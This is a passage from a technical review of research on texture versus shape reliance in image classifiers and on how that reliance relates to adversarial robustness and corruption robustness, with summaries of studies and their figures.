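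Much of this may happen simply because the swapped images are weaker attacks than the originals. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on weaker attacks improved clean accuracy or resistance to corruptions. Adversarial phase images also helped, although they combine clean amplitudes with attacked phases and so should teach the network the opposite of what was intended. Training on ordinary adversarial images, with the budget reduced until they fool the network as often as the swapped images do, would show whether the split between amplitude and phase matters.

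The method did little to improve robustness on larger problems. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under PGD only from 20.8% to 21.1%, though it raised clean accuracy from 54.4% to 63.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training with one-step adversarial amplitude images gave 0.5% accuracy under PGD, the same as random guessing, while training with ordinary adversarial images gave 1.9%.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (2025) uses the phase and amplitude spectra separately to design prompts, which are adjustments that help a network classify attacked images without retraining it. Like a filter placed in front of a network, this defence needs testing against an attacker who takes the prompts into account when computing the perturbation.

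### Transformers and hidden layers

*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) measured how often the swap changes a network's answer, which the earlier papers did not, and also applied the swap to the layers inside a network. The study used 2,488 pairs of images from 100 ImageNet classes and tested four networks: the transformer ViT-B/16, ResNet-50, and GFNet and PRISM2D, which filter their internal signals in the Fourier domain.

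When Yıldırım swapped the spectra of the photographs themselves, GFNet and PRISM2D gave the phase donor's label only about 14% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. This supports the view that networks don't follow phase as people do. However, the paper's text doesn't report how often the models gave the amplitude donor's label, so many of the other answers may have matched neither donor.

Swaps inside the networks gave the opposite result. Yıldırım combined the magnitudes of one image's hidden values with the phases of another's. The hidden values in ViT-B/16 are real numbers, so their signs served as phase. By the last block, the prediction matched the image that supplied the signs 91% of the time. ResNet-50 seemed not to respond at first, because its layers set negative values to zero and leave no signs to exchange. When Yıldırım made the swap just before that step, swaps in the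 late layers made the prediction match the image that supplied the signs up to 88% of the time. Replacing each image's magnitudes with an average over many images left ViT-B/16 above 90% accuracy but reduced ResNet-50 to near chance.

The sign of a hidden value differs from the phase of a wave in the photograph, because earlier layers compute the sign from the whole photograph and it can depend on amplitudes as much as on phases. A network can therefore encode its answer in signs and still be sensitive to amplitude at the input, as the 14% figure suggests. Yıldırım's experiments included no adversarial attacks, so they don't show whether networks that settle on such a code earlier are harder to fool.

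## Measuring reliance on texture and shape

The amplitude spectrum is only a partial measure of texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested reliance on texture more directly, using images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. ResNet-50 mostly classified these images by texture, whereas people mostly used shape. This result became the best-known evidence that networks use cues that people ignore. Later studies criticize the images and the scoring, and dispute the conclusion.

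### The cue-conflict test

The images come from style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. It relies on the internal responses of a network trained to recognise images. From the picture that supplies the shape, it keeps the responses at each position. From the picture that supplies the texture, it keeps only how strongly each pair of features occurs together, summed over the whole picture:

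G(i, j) = Σₖ F(i, k) · F(j, k)

Here F(i, k) is the response of feature i at position k. The sum discards position, so G describes texture but not layout. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its feature responses resemble those of the shape picture and its G values resemble those of the texture picture.

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car, clock and elephant. They also chose 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals these were mostly patches of skin or fur, and for manufactured objects they were pictures crowded with copies of the object. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study recognised. From the 7,680 possible combinations of photograph and texture, they made 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category.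 Shape and texture belong to the same category in 80 of these images and conflict in the other 1,200.

The researchers tested ten people with neutral instructions, telling them that there was no right or wrong answer. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a patch of noise to cut short further visual processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which the researchers mapped onto the same 16 categories. The full study included 97 observers and 48,560 trials across nine experiments.

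When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings of the same objects. This could mean that they needed texture, or only that they had not been trained on such pictures. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to avoid that ambiguity, because the images it produces look more like photographs.

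### What the score leaves out

The shape bias score is

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

where nₛ is the number of images answered by shape and nₜ the number answered by texture. Suppose a network answers 200 of the 1,280 images by shape and 600 by texture. Its shape bias is 25%, but the score ignores the other 480 images, or 37.5%. In 80 of those the shape and texture agree, and in the remaining 400 the network named neither.

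Shape bias excludes about as many images when it is measured on real networks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 that classified 11.7% of the conflict images by shape and 48.4% by texture. Its shape bias was therefore 19.5%, a figure that excludes the 40% of images on which it gave some other answer.

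The score can also rise when a network gets no better at recognising shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet labels and another to detect how far a picture had been rotated, then gave both a new final classifier. The rotation network had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for the network trained on labels. Most of the difference came from answering by texture less often (29.8% against 48.2%), as the rotation network answered by shape only slightly more often (14.2% against 13.5%).

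Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias score as one with 80% and 20%. They saw this problem in practice when they rounded the internal numbers of ResNets from 32 bits down to as few as 2. As the rounding became coarser, the networks' accuracy on ImageNet fell and their shape bias rose. Judged by shape bias alone, the less accurate networks would seem to see more like people.

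### Training on repainted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues pushed ResNet-50 towards shape by training it on Stylized-ImageNet, which contains one copy of every ImageNet picture, repainted in a style taken from a collection of 79,434 paintings. They used a faster kind of style transfer than for the cue-conflict images, so a network couldn't score well on those images merely by getting used to one repainting method.

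An ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-five accuracy of 92.9% on ImageNet pictures but only 16.4% on repainted ones. After training on repainted pictures, its top-five accuracy was 79.0% on repainted pictures and 82.6% on ordinary ones, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

The researchers also checked that repainting had removed the useful texture. They used BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that combine evidence from small patches and can't relate distant parts of a picture. The version limited to 9×9-pixel patches reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet using only local detail, but 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet.

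The results show that a texture preference isn't built into ResNet-50. Removing it entirely by training only on repainted pictures lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary pictures to 60.2%, against 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of picture and then again on ordinary ones raised this to 76.7%.

### Where the preference comes from

Hermann and colleagues first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on conflict images, labeled by shape in some runs and by texture in others. The most controlled comparison used Navon figures, large letters made of small copies of another letter, because the two tasks differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Hermann and colleagues then looked for the cause of texture bias in how networks are usually trained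 on ImageNet.

One cause of texture bias is random cropping. In standard training, the network sees a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. Such a crop may show an animal's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues used crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

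Changing the colours of training images, blurring them and adding noise had a larger effect when combined. Each row of the table adds a change to those above it.

| ResNet-50 training | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour changes, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
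| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Here the score rose partly because the networks recognised more shapes, and their shape answers more than tripled. None of these changes involves style transfer, so a network can prefer shape without it in training.

The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. But ordinary training with SimCLR's alterations gave 40.4%, so the alterations explain the gain better than the objective does. Network design also had a fairly small effect. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention, the operation that transformers use, lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%.

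The networks also encoded more information about shape than their classifications reflected. Hermann and colleagues froze ordinary ImageNet networks and trained a simple classifier on their internal responses to the conflict images. Using responses from the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, this classifier identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to recover than texture. Some of the shape information was lost in later layers, so a network can classify an image by texture even though its earlier layers encode the shape.

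### Problems with the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the cue-conflict images and procedure. The texture cue also carries colour and pieces of shape, such as contours and parts of outlines. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole image receives more texture than shape. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that show outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

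A control by Geirhos and colleagues supports the objection about the background. They cut texture pictures to the outline of another object and left the rest white. Networks preferred texture less strongly on these images, while people still preferred shape. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that the control is hard to interpret because the images don't separate shape and texture cleanly.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the cues. Eighty-eight participants each classified 100 images from the cue-conflict set and a new one. On a standard measure of agreement between observers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the cue-conflict images scored 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people often couldn't tell what the texture was, that explains some of their strong preference for shape.

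The measured reliance on shape also depends on which labels the network can choose from. On average across the convolutional networks tested, the shape label ranked first among all 1,000 ImageNet classes for 4% of images, and the texture label for 21%. Restricting the choice to the test's 16 categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, so shape's share of the answers that matched either label rose from 16% to 40%. The restriction is reasonable because people also picked from 16 categories, but it counts answers that the network would not otherwise have given.

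Kim and colleagues built a replacement that shows each cue on its own. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes, half recognisable mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and half mainly by texture, such as brain coral. For each image they find the rank r of the correct label among all 1,000 classes and average 1/r. A first place scores 1, a second place 0.5 and a hundredth place 0.01. This gives separate sensitivities to shape and to texture, from which they also compute a preference:

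shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the cue-conflict images but 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new images. Adversarially trained networks looked more shape-biased than the baseline on the cue-conflict images but not on the new ones. Under coarser rounding, sensitivity to both texture and shape fell, which is more consistent with the networks' falling accuracy than with a growing preference for shape.

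However, the new test measures something different, because its images contain no conflict between cues. It can show that a network recognises both shape and texture, but not which would determine its classification if they conflicted. The shape and texture classes are also different objects, so if hourglasses were easier to recognise than brain coral, the network would appear biased towards shape. Kim and colleagues judged the test partly by whether its results matched their expectations about different training methods. This is a reasonable check, but it is weak evidence where those expectations are disputed.

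### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue a network follows when cues conflict may not be the one it needs to classify ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened shape, texture or colour in otherwise normal photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into square tiles and shuffling them. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall outline, which they call global shape. A 6×6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts of objects, or local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

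The experiment used 800 ImageNet pictures, 50 for each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Twenty people saw one version of each picture for a fifth of a second. They chose from a list of category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table shows how much of their accuracy on unaltered pictures people and networks kept on the altered versions, as a share.

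| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
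| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape did the most harm to every network and to people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. They suggest that this may also explain the original cue-conflict result. A picture of many bottles counts as a texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, but each bottle in it has a shape, so a network that answers "bottle" could be responding to the texture or to the shape.

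Modern training made ResNet-50 less dependent on local shape, but EfficientNet and two other convolutional designs remained highly dependent on it. CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions, was closest to people in every condition except colour removal, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

The table also supports part of the original claim. People lost 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. That network also lost slightly more accuracy from smoothed texture than from a disrupted outline. So it may rely on local shape more than on texture but still rely on texture far more than people do.

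The selected pictures are ones that one ResNet-50 finds easy, so they probably show typical objects with several clear cues, and results on harder pictures could differ. The tiles also introduce sharp false edges, as Burgert and colleagues note, and a network could fail because of them.

They then applied the method to everyday, medical and satellite pictures, training a separate ResNet-50 for each of five datasets per domain. Disrupting shape hurt performance most on everyday pictures. On most medical datasets, removing colour greatly reduced performance. Satellite networks depended heavily on texture and, to a lesser extent, on colour, probably because fields and housing estates are recognisable as patterns. Whether convolutional networks rely on shape or texture therefore depends on the kind of picture.

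### Comparing the damage

The suppression test assumes that the alterations are equally severe, but Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest that they aren't. By their measure, smoothing with almost the same filter setting as in the human test left 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the 6×6 grid left 18% of the shape. The larger loss of accuracy under shuffling may therefore be partly due to the greater loss of information.

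Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, show that measurements of texture and shape reliance can be misleading. Shifting an image sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape score, even though the object is still easy to recognize. They propose instead to measure how much harder the categories become to tell apart when images are altered.

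Their method describes each picture by the strength of its detail at several scales and positions, without using a neural network. It then finds the directions in which the 16 categories of unaltered pictures differ most, and computes

J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

The Semantic Degradation Index, or SDI, is 1 − J(altered)/J(clean). If an alteration halves J, its SDI is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues altered images with either Gaussian blur or warping, each at many strengths, and compared how much accuracy networks kept when the two alterations had similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

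Much of this reversal comes from the choice of alterations. Jiang and colleagues replaced tile shuffling with warping, which doesn't cut up the picture, and replaced the bilateral filter with a plain blur. Even before they matched the damage, four of the five networks did worse under a typical blur than under a typical warp. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet, which had kept 75.5% under blur and 72.7% under warping.

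Blur removes texture, but like any low-pass filter, it also weakens contours. One of the paper's shape measures fell to 57% of its clean value under the typical blur. The result may therefore show a reliance on fine detail of any kind, which is closer to the frequency version of the reliance claim than to the texture version.

The SDI may also overstate the damage an alteration does, because of overfitting. Jiang and colleagues fitted the directions to the same 800 pictures that give the clean value of J, using up to 512 measurements per picture. A fit with that much freedom can separate the clean pictures better than it would separate new ones. The researchers found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but those can have the same problem if they use the same fitted directions.

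In both suppression studies, some newer designs resisted the alterations better. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the five transformers kept an average of 83.6% of their accuracy under blur, compared with 68.3% for the five convolutional networks. Under warping, the averages were 84.2% and 72.3%.

### Texture in ordinary photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for texture effects in unaltered photographs. They gave a network pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded which objects it predicted. If it usually predicted "zebra" for stripes, they treated stripes as strongly associated with zebras. They then assigned each ImageNet photograph the texture whose typical predictions best matched the network's predictions for that photograph. Accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher on photographs with the texture most associated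 with their class than on photographs with other textures.

The method is partly circular because it identifies the texture from the network's own prediction. If the network classifies a photograph of a snake as a honeycomb, the method will tend to assign it a honeycomb-like texture whether or not it has one, and the mistake will then seem to come from an unusual texture. Ten graduate students independently chose the same texture as the method for 61% of the pictures, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This shows that the labels often reflect something visible, but it doesn't remove the circularity for the pictures that the network misclassifies. A stronger test would use textures identified by people throughout.

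### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model, so users can ask about a picture in ordinary words. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models from 2023 and 2024 on the cue-conflict images. In one task, the models chose among the 16 categories in a multiple-choice question, and in another they wrote a short description. Average shape bias was 61.6% for the questions and 63.9% for the descriptions, far above ResNet-50's 22% and well below the 96% measured for people.

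Much of the difference from ResNet-50 comes from the image encoder. Many of the models use a version of CLIP that has a shape bias of about 60% by itself. The language model also has some influence, since full models scored between 9.5 percentage points lower and 7.4 points higher than their encoders. The three models whose probabilities the researchers examined nearly always gave their final answer a high probability. For one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture labels were the top two choices only 17.7% of the time. The encoder passes on both cues, but the language model seems to use one and largely discard the other.

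The wording of the question partly changed the balance between shape and texture. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for the shape or the texture, and also had a language model search for prompts that pushed shape bias as far as possible in either direction. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72%, with little change in accuracy. Prompts usually moved answers towards texture more easily than towards shape. The search used the test images themselves, so this range may not hold for new images. Instructions also had only a partial effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues asked ten observers to ignore the shape and name the texture, shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%.

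Gavrikov and colleagues also built a frequency version of the test, blending the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. With a neutral question, 34.5% of InternVL-Chat 1.1's scored answers and 52.4% of LLaVA-NeXT 7B's matched the low-frequency picture. The best prompts moved these figures by about four points at most. Both models had favoured shape on the cue-conflict images, but InternVL-Chat 1.1 clearly favoured high frequencies here, which is direct evidence that preferences for shape and for low frequencies are different properties.

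Two newer studies tested image encoders rather than complete models. Kim and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, consistently preferred shape on their own images but showed no clear preference on the cue-conflict images. Burgert and colleagues found CLIP close to people under suppression. Both results suggest that encoders trained on captions favour shape, but neither shows how much the latest complete models rely on each cue.

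### What each test allows one to say

A cue-conflict score describes a choice between two labels on stylised images. The original ResNet-50's score shows that it named the texture about three and a half times as often as the shape on those images, but not that texture accounts for 78% of its decisions on ordinary photographs. Anyone using the score to judge a network should also report how often the network named the shape and how often it named the texture, and compare both rates with those of another network tested on the same images with the same labels.

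Experiments that suppress a cue support firmer comparisons between observers than between cues. If a network loses much more accuracy than people do under the same smoothing, it depends more on whatever the smoothing removed. Ranking shape against texture requires alterations of equal severity, and the two studies that tried to rank them used different alterations and reached opposite conclusions. A safe report would name the alteration and its strength, and say "tile shuffling" instead of "shape" where the distinction matters.

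Testing a network on images with a single cue shows whether it can recognise that cue by itself. Classifiers trained on a layer's activations, like those of Hermann and colleagues, show whether information about the cue survives to that layer. Neither test shows whether the network uses the cue when others are available. For vision-language models, any score also depends on the prompt and the answer options.

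These tests support the limited claim that ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training relies on surface detail more than people do, and that changes in training alone can remove much of that reliance. They don't establish that texture is the network's main cue on ordinary photographs, and none of them measures whether a network that relies less on texture is harder to attack.

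## Whether networks that rely less on texture are harder to fool

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, and most tests show that it also makes the network rely less on texture, though some researchers dispute this. If reliance on texture were what made networks easy to fool, networks that learned to prefer shape in some other way should also resist attacks better, but there is almost no evidence that they do.

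### What adversarial training does to texture reliance

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained 11 ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256. Nine had adversarial training, using either PGD or the one-step attack at various budgets, and one had standard training. The last was a control, trained on ordinary images but deliberately underfitted so that its clean accuracy was about the same as that of the adversarially trained networks. They included it because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and a less accurate classifier might react differently to altered images for that reason alone.

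They altered the test images in three ways. Stylising, or repainting in random styles, disrupted texture, and tile shuffling disrupted shape. Saturation pushed each pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards black or white:

v′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image doesn't change. At p = 8 a light grey of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at p = 1,024 it is almost white, so surface shading disappears while outlines remain.

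The table shows results for some of these networks. Accuracy under attack is accuracy against 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. Accuracy on stylised pictures includes only pictures that the network classified correctly before stylising.

| Training | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, under PGD | Caltech-256, stylised | Tiny ImageNet, under PGD | Tiny ImageNet, stylised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
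| Underfitted | 69.0% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| PGD at 1/255 | 79.1% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 0.2% | 18.3% |
| PGD at 4/255 | 72.2% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 6.9% | 20.5% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 66.4% | 31.2% | 19.8% | 14.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step at 4/255 | 73.9% | 15.2% | 22.0% | 0.1% | 20.2% |

The adversarially trained networks did better than the standard one on stylised pictures. The underfitted network did not, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the gain. The adversarially trained networks also kept more accuracy as saturation increased and usually lost more when the tiles were shuffled. Zhang and Zhu conclude that these networks rely more on shape and less on texture.

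Tolerance of new textures did not increase with robustness. Training at a budget of only 1/255 produced the whole gain on stylised Caltech-256 pictures, but that network kept 1.7% accuracy under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the network trained with the one-step attack at 4/255 recognised nearly three times as many stylised pictures as the standard network, but it still misclassified almost every attacked picture. These weakly trained networks may resist attacks at smaller budgets, but their tolerance of texture changes did not protect them at 8/255.

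The kind of attack used in training matters too. Zhang and Zhu trained a network against an attack that shifts and bends the image instead of changing its pixel values. This network resisted PGD no better than a standard network did. Maps of the pixels its answers were most sensitive to differed from the PGD-trained network's maps about as much as a standard network's maps did.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, extended the comparison to full ImageNet and three network designs. They trained each design against seven-step PGD with an L2 budget of 3, or about 2/255 per pixel value when spread evenly over an ImageNet picture. They compared each adversarially trained network with a standard one of the same design, and measured shape bias with the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. Each table cell gives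 the standard network's result first and the adversarially trained network's second. The last three rows use only photographs that both networks classified correctly before the alteration.

| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet accuracy | 56.5% → 39.8% | 69.8% → 43.6% | 76.1% → 57.9% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.2% → 22.3% | 0.1% → 31.2% | 0.4% → 36.1% |
| Shape bias | 26.4% → 65.3% | 25.1% → 65.6% | 22.2% → 70.4% |
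| Accuracy, shuffled tiles | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
| Accuracy, black and white only | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Accuracy, stylised | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |

Adversarial training raised shape bias from about 25% to 67% on average. These scores leave out the 27–44% of the 1,200 images for which a network's label matched neither the shape nor the texture. The tests on altered photographs don't exclude images in this way, and their results mostly agree. However, the adversarially trained GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard version on stylised photographs, although the paper says that robust networks consistently did better on all the texture-free sets.

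### What the hidden units detect

A network can classify images by shape without containing units that specialise in shape. Chen and colleagues studied each network's channels, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern at every position. They compared human-drawn labels for about 1,400 concepts with the places where each channel responded, then named the channel after the concept that overlapped best. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training made the network rely less on texture when classifying, yet it increased the number of texture detectors by 34% and doubled the number of colour detectors. Object detectors fell by 20% and detectors of object parts by 26%.

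Chen and colleagues switched off one channel at a time and counted how many shape answers and how many texture answers the network lost on cue-conflict images. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture channel removed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, the two losses were about equal, and the colour and object channels showed no strong preference either. Chen and colleagues describe these channels as generalists that detect simple patterns.

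In the standard AlexNet, one channel labelled as a texture detector also helped with shape. Its label was "spiralled", and it responded to circular patterns, including car wheels and clocks. Switching it off changed 18 answers that had matched the shape and 22 that had matched the texture. A channel's label from this method is therefore a poor guide to whether it supports shape or texture.

Two other findings suggest that the shift towards shape is shallower than the cue-conflict scores imply. Kim and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and saw a rise in shape preference on cue-conflict images (p = 0.00005) but not on their own single-cue images (p = 0.49). Their separate measures of sensitivity indicated that adversarial training hadn't improved the recognition of either cue. That is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-50 of Chen and colleagues, which recognised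 three times as many black-and-white pictures after adversarial training. Kim and colleagues had also expected no change, and took the null result as support for their test.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images that imitate how human vision develops. These networks had a higher shape bias than an adversarially trained network, whose bias was well below the human range. Their internal responses grouped pictures by abstract shape, while those of the adversarially trained network, like the baseline's, grouped them mainly by scene. The shape-bias comparison used a single trained copy of each network, so small differences in shape bias could be due to chance.

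### Attacks on networks trained to prefer shape

To test whether a shape preference makes a network harder to fool, researchers would need to give a network that preference without adversarial training and then attack it with PGD or AutoAttack. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained such a network but tested it with only a one-step attack.

One study combined the shape of one training picture with the texture of another and trained a network to give both labels, weighted 0.8 towards the shape, so that it would use both cues. The study compared the result with ResNet-50s trained in other ways, including the one that Geirhos and colleagues had trained only on repainted pictures. The attack used in the comparison had an L∞ budget of 16/255.

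| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | Stylised pictures | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4% | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| Repainted pictures only | 60.2% | 56.2% | 5.6% |
| Shape and texture labels | 76.9% | 17.4% | 27.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| CutMix with MoEx | 79.0% | 5.0% | 41.0% |

The network that relied least on texture was the easiest to fool. It recognised more than half of the stylised pictures, but its accuracy under attack was only a third of the standard network's. CutMix with MoEx, which trains on blends of pictures and of their internal features, had the lowest accuracy on stylised pictures and the highest under attack. DeepAugment with AugMix, which trains on pictures with strong random alterations, nearly tripled accuracy on stylised pictures but raised accuracy under attack by less than two points.

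Training with both labels raised accuracy under a one-step attack by ten points for ResNet-50 and by 14 points for the larger ResNet-152, but this attack is too weak to show that the gain is real. The standard ResNet-50 kept 17.1% accuracy here, while the one Chen and colleagues tested kept 0.4% under seven steps of PGD, with a perturbation only about one eighth as long. The ten-point gain could disappear entirely under PGD. Training on images with swapped amplitude spectra, which also makes a texture-like cue unreliable, left CIFAR-10 networks below chance under PGD.

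The network trained only on repainted pictures is the most useful case, because Chen and colleagues examined it too. Its shape bias was 81.4%, compared with 70.4% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Both had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard network. The adversarially trained network kept 36.1% accuracy under PGD, while the one trained on repainted pictures kept 5.6% under a one-step attack with a larger budget. These figures aren't directly comparable because the attacks differed. However, the repainted-picture network also did worse than the standard one under identical conditions, which is the opposite of what the texture explanation predicts.

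### Shape preference and ordinary image damage

Geirhos and colleagues had suggested that a preference for shape explains why training on repainted pictures helps against common corruptions. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested this by increasing shape bias in ways that didn't all involve changing the style. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, usually starting with altered pictures and then adding ordinary ones. One set of altered pictures was made up of edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines with no texture.

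All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in that accuracy couldn't explain the results. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

| First stage of training | Answers by shape | Answers by texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
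| Repainted pictures | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted pictures | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with ordinary pictures | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Across the six networks, the number of shape answers is practically uncorrelated with accuracy on corrupted images (about −0.04). Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The best network kept texture from the original photographs and had a fairly low shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles act as strong data augmentation, which improves robustness to corruptions and raises shape bias as a by-product. Styles borrowed from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

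Adversarial training can also increase a network's shape bias while making it less robust to image corruption. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it more than doubled the shape bias of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Average accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C rose from 35% to 45% for AlexNet, but fell from 58% to 39% for GoogLeNet and from 57% to 49% for ResNet-50.

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, studied 43 image classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and models that combine vision and language. They made a shape version of each picture with a smoothing process that spreads colour along edges but not across them. For the texture version they divided the picture into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same picture. Besides a shape bias score, they calculated

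R = (Q_S + Q_T) / (2 · Q_O)

where Q_S, Q_T and Q_O are accuracies on the shape version, the texture version and the original. R is high when a network can manage with either cue alone. ResNet-101 scored 33% on the shape versions, 85% on the texture versions and 99% on the originals, which gives 0.59. ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network, reached 0.91.

The study's shape bias score agreed strongly with the cue-conflict score, but R predicted resistance to image corruptions better than the cue-conflict score did. ConvNeXt-L had a lower cue-conflict shape bias than another convolutional network, RegNetY (0.35 against 0.46), yet it resisted five kinds of corruption better on average (0.78 against 0.71). This suggests that being able to use both shape and texture helps more than preferring shape. The robustness tests used corruptions such as noise, contrast loss and filtering, not adversarial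 perturbations, so they can't show whether the same holds under attack.

### Why correlations across networks are hard to read

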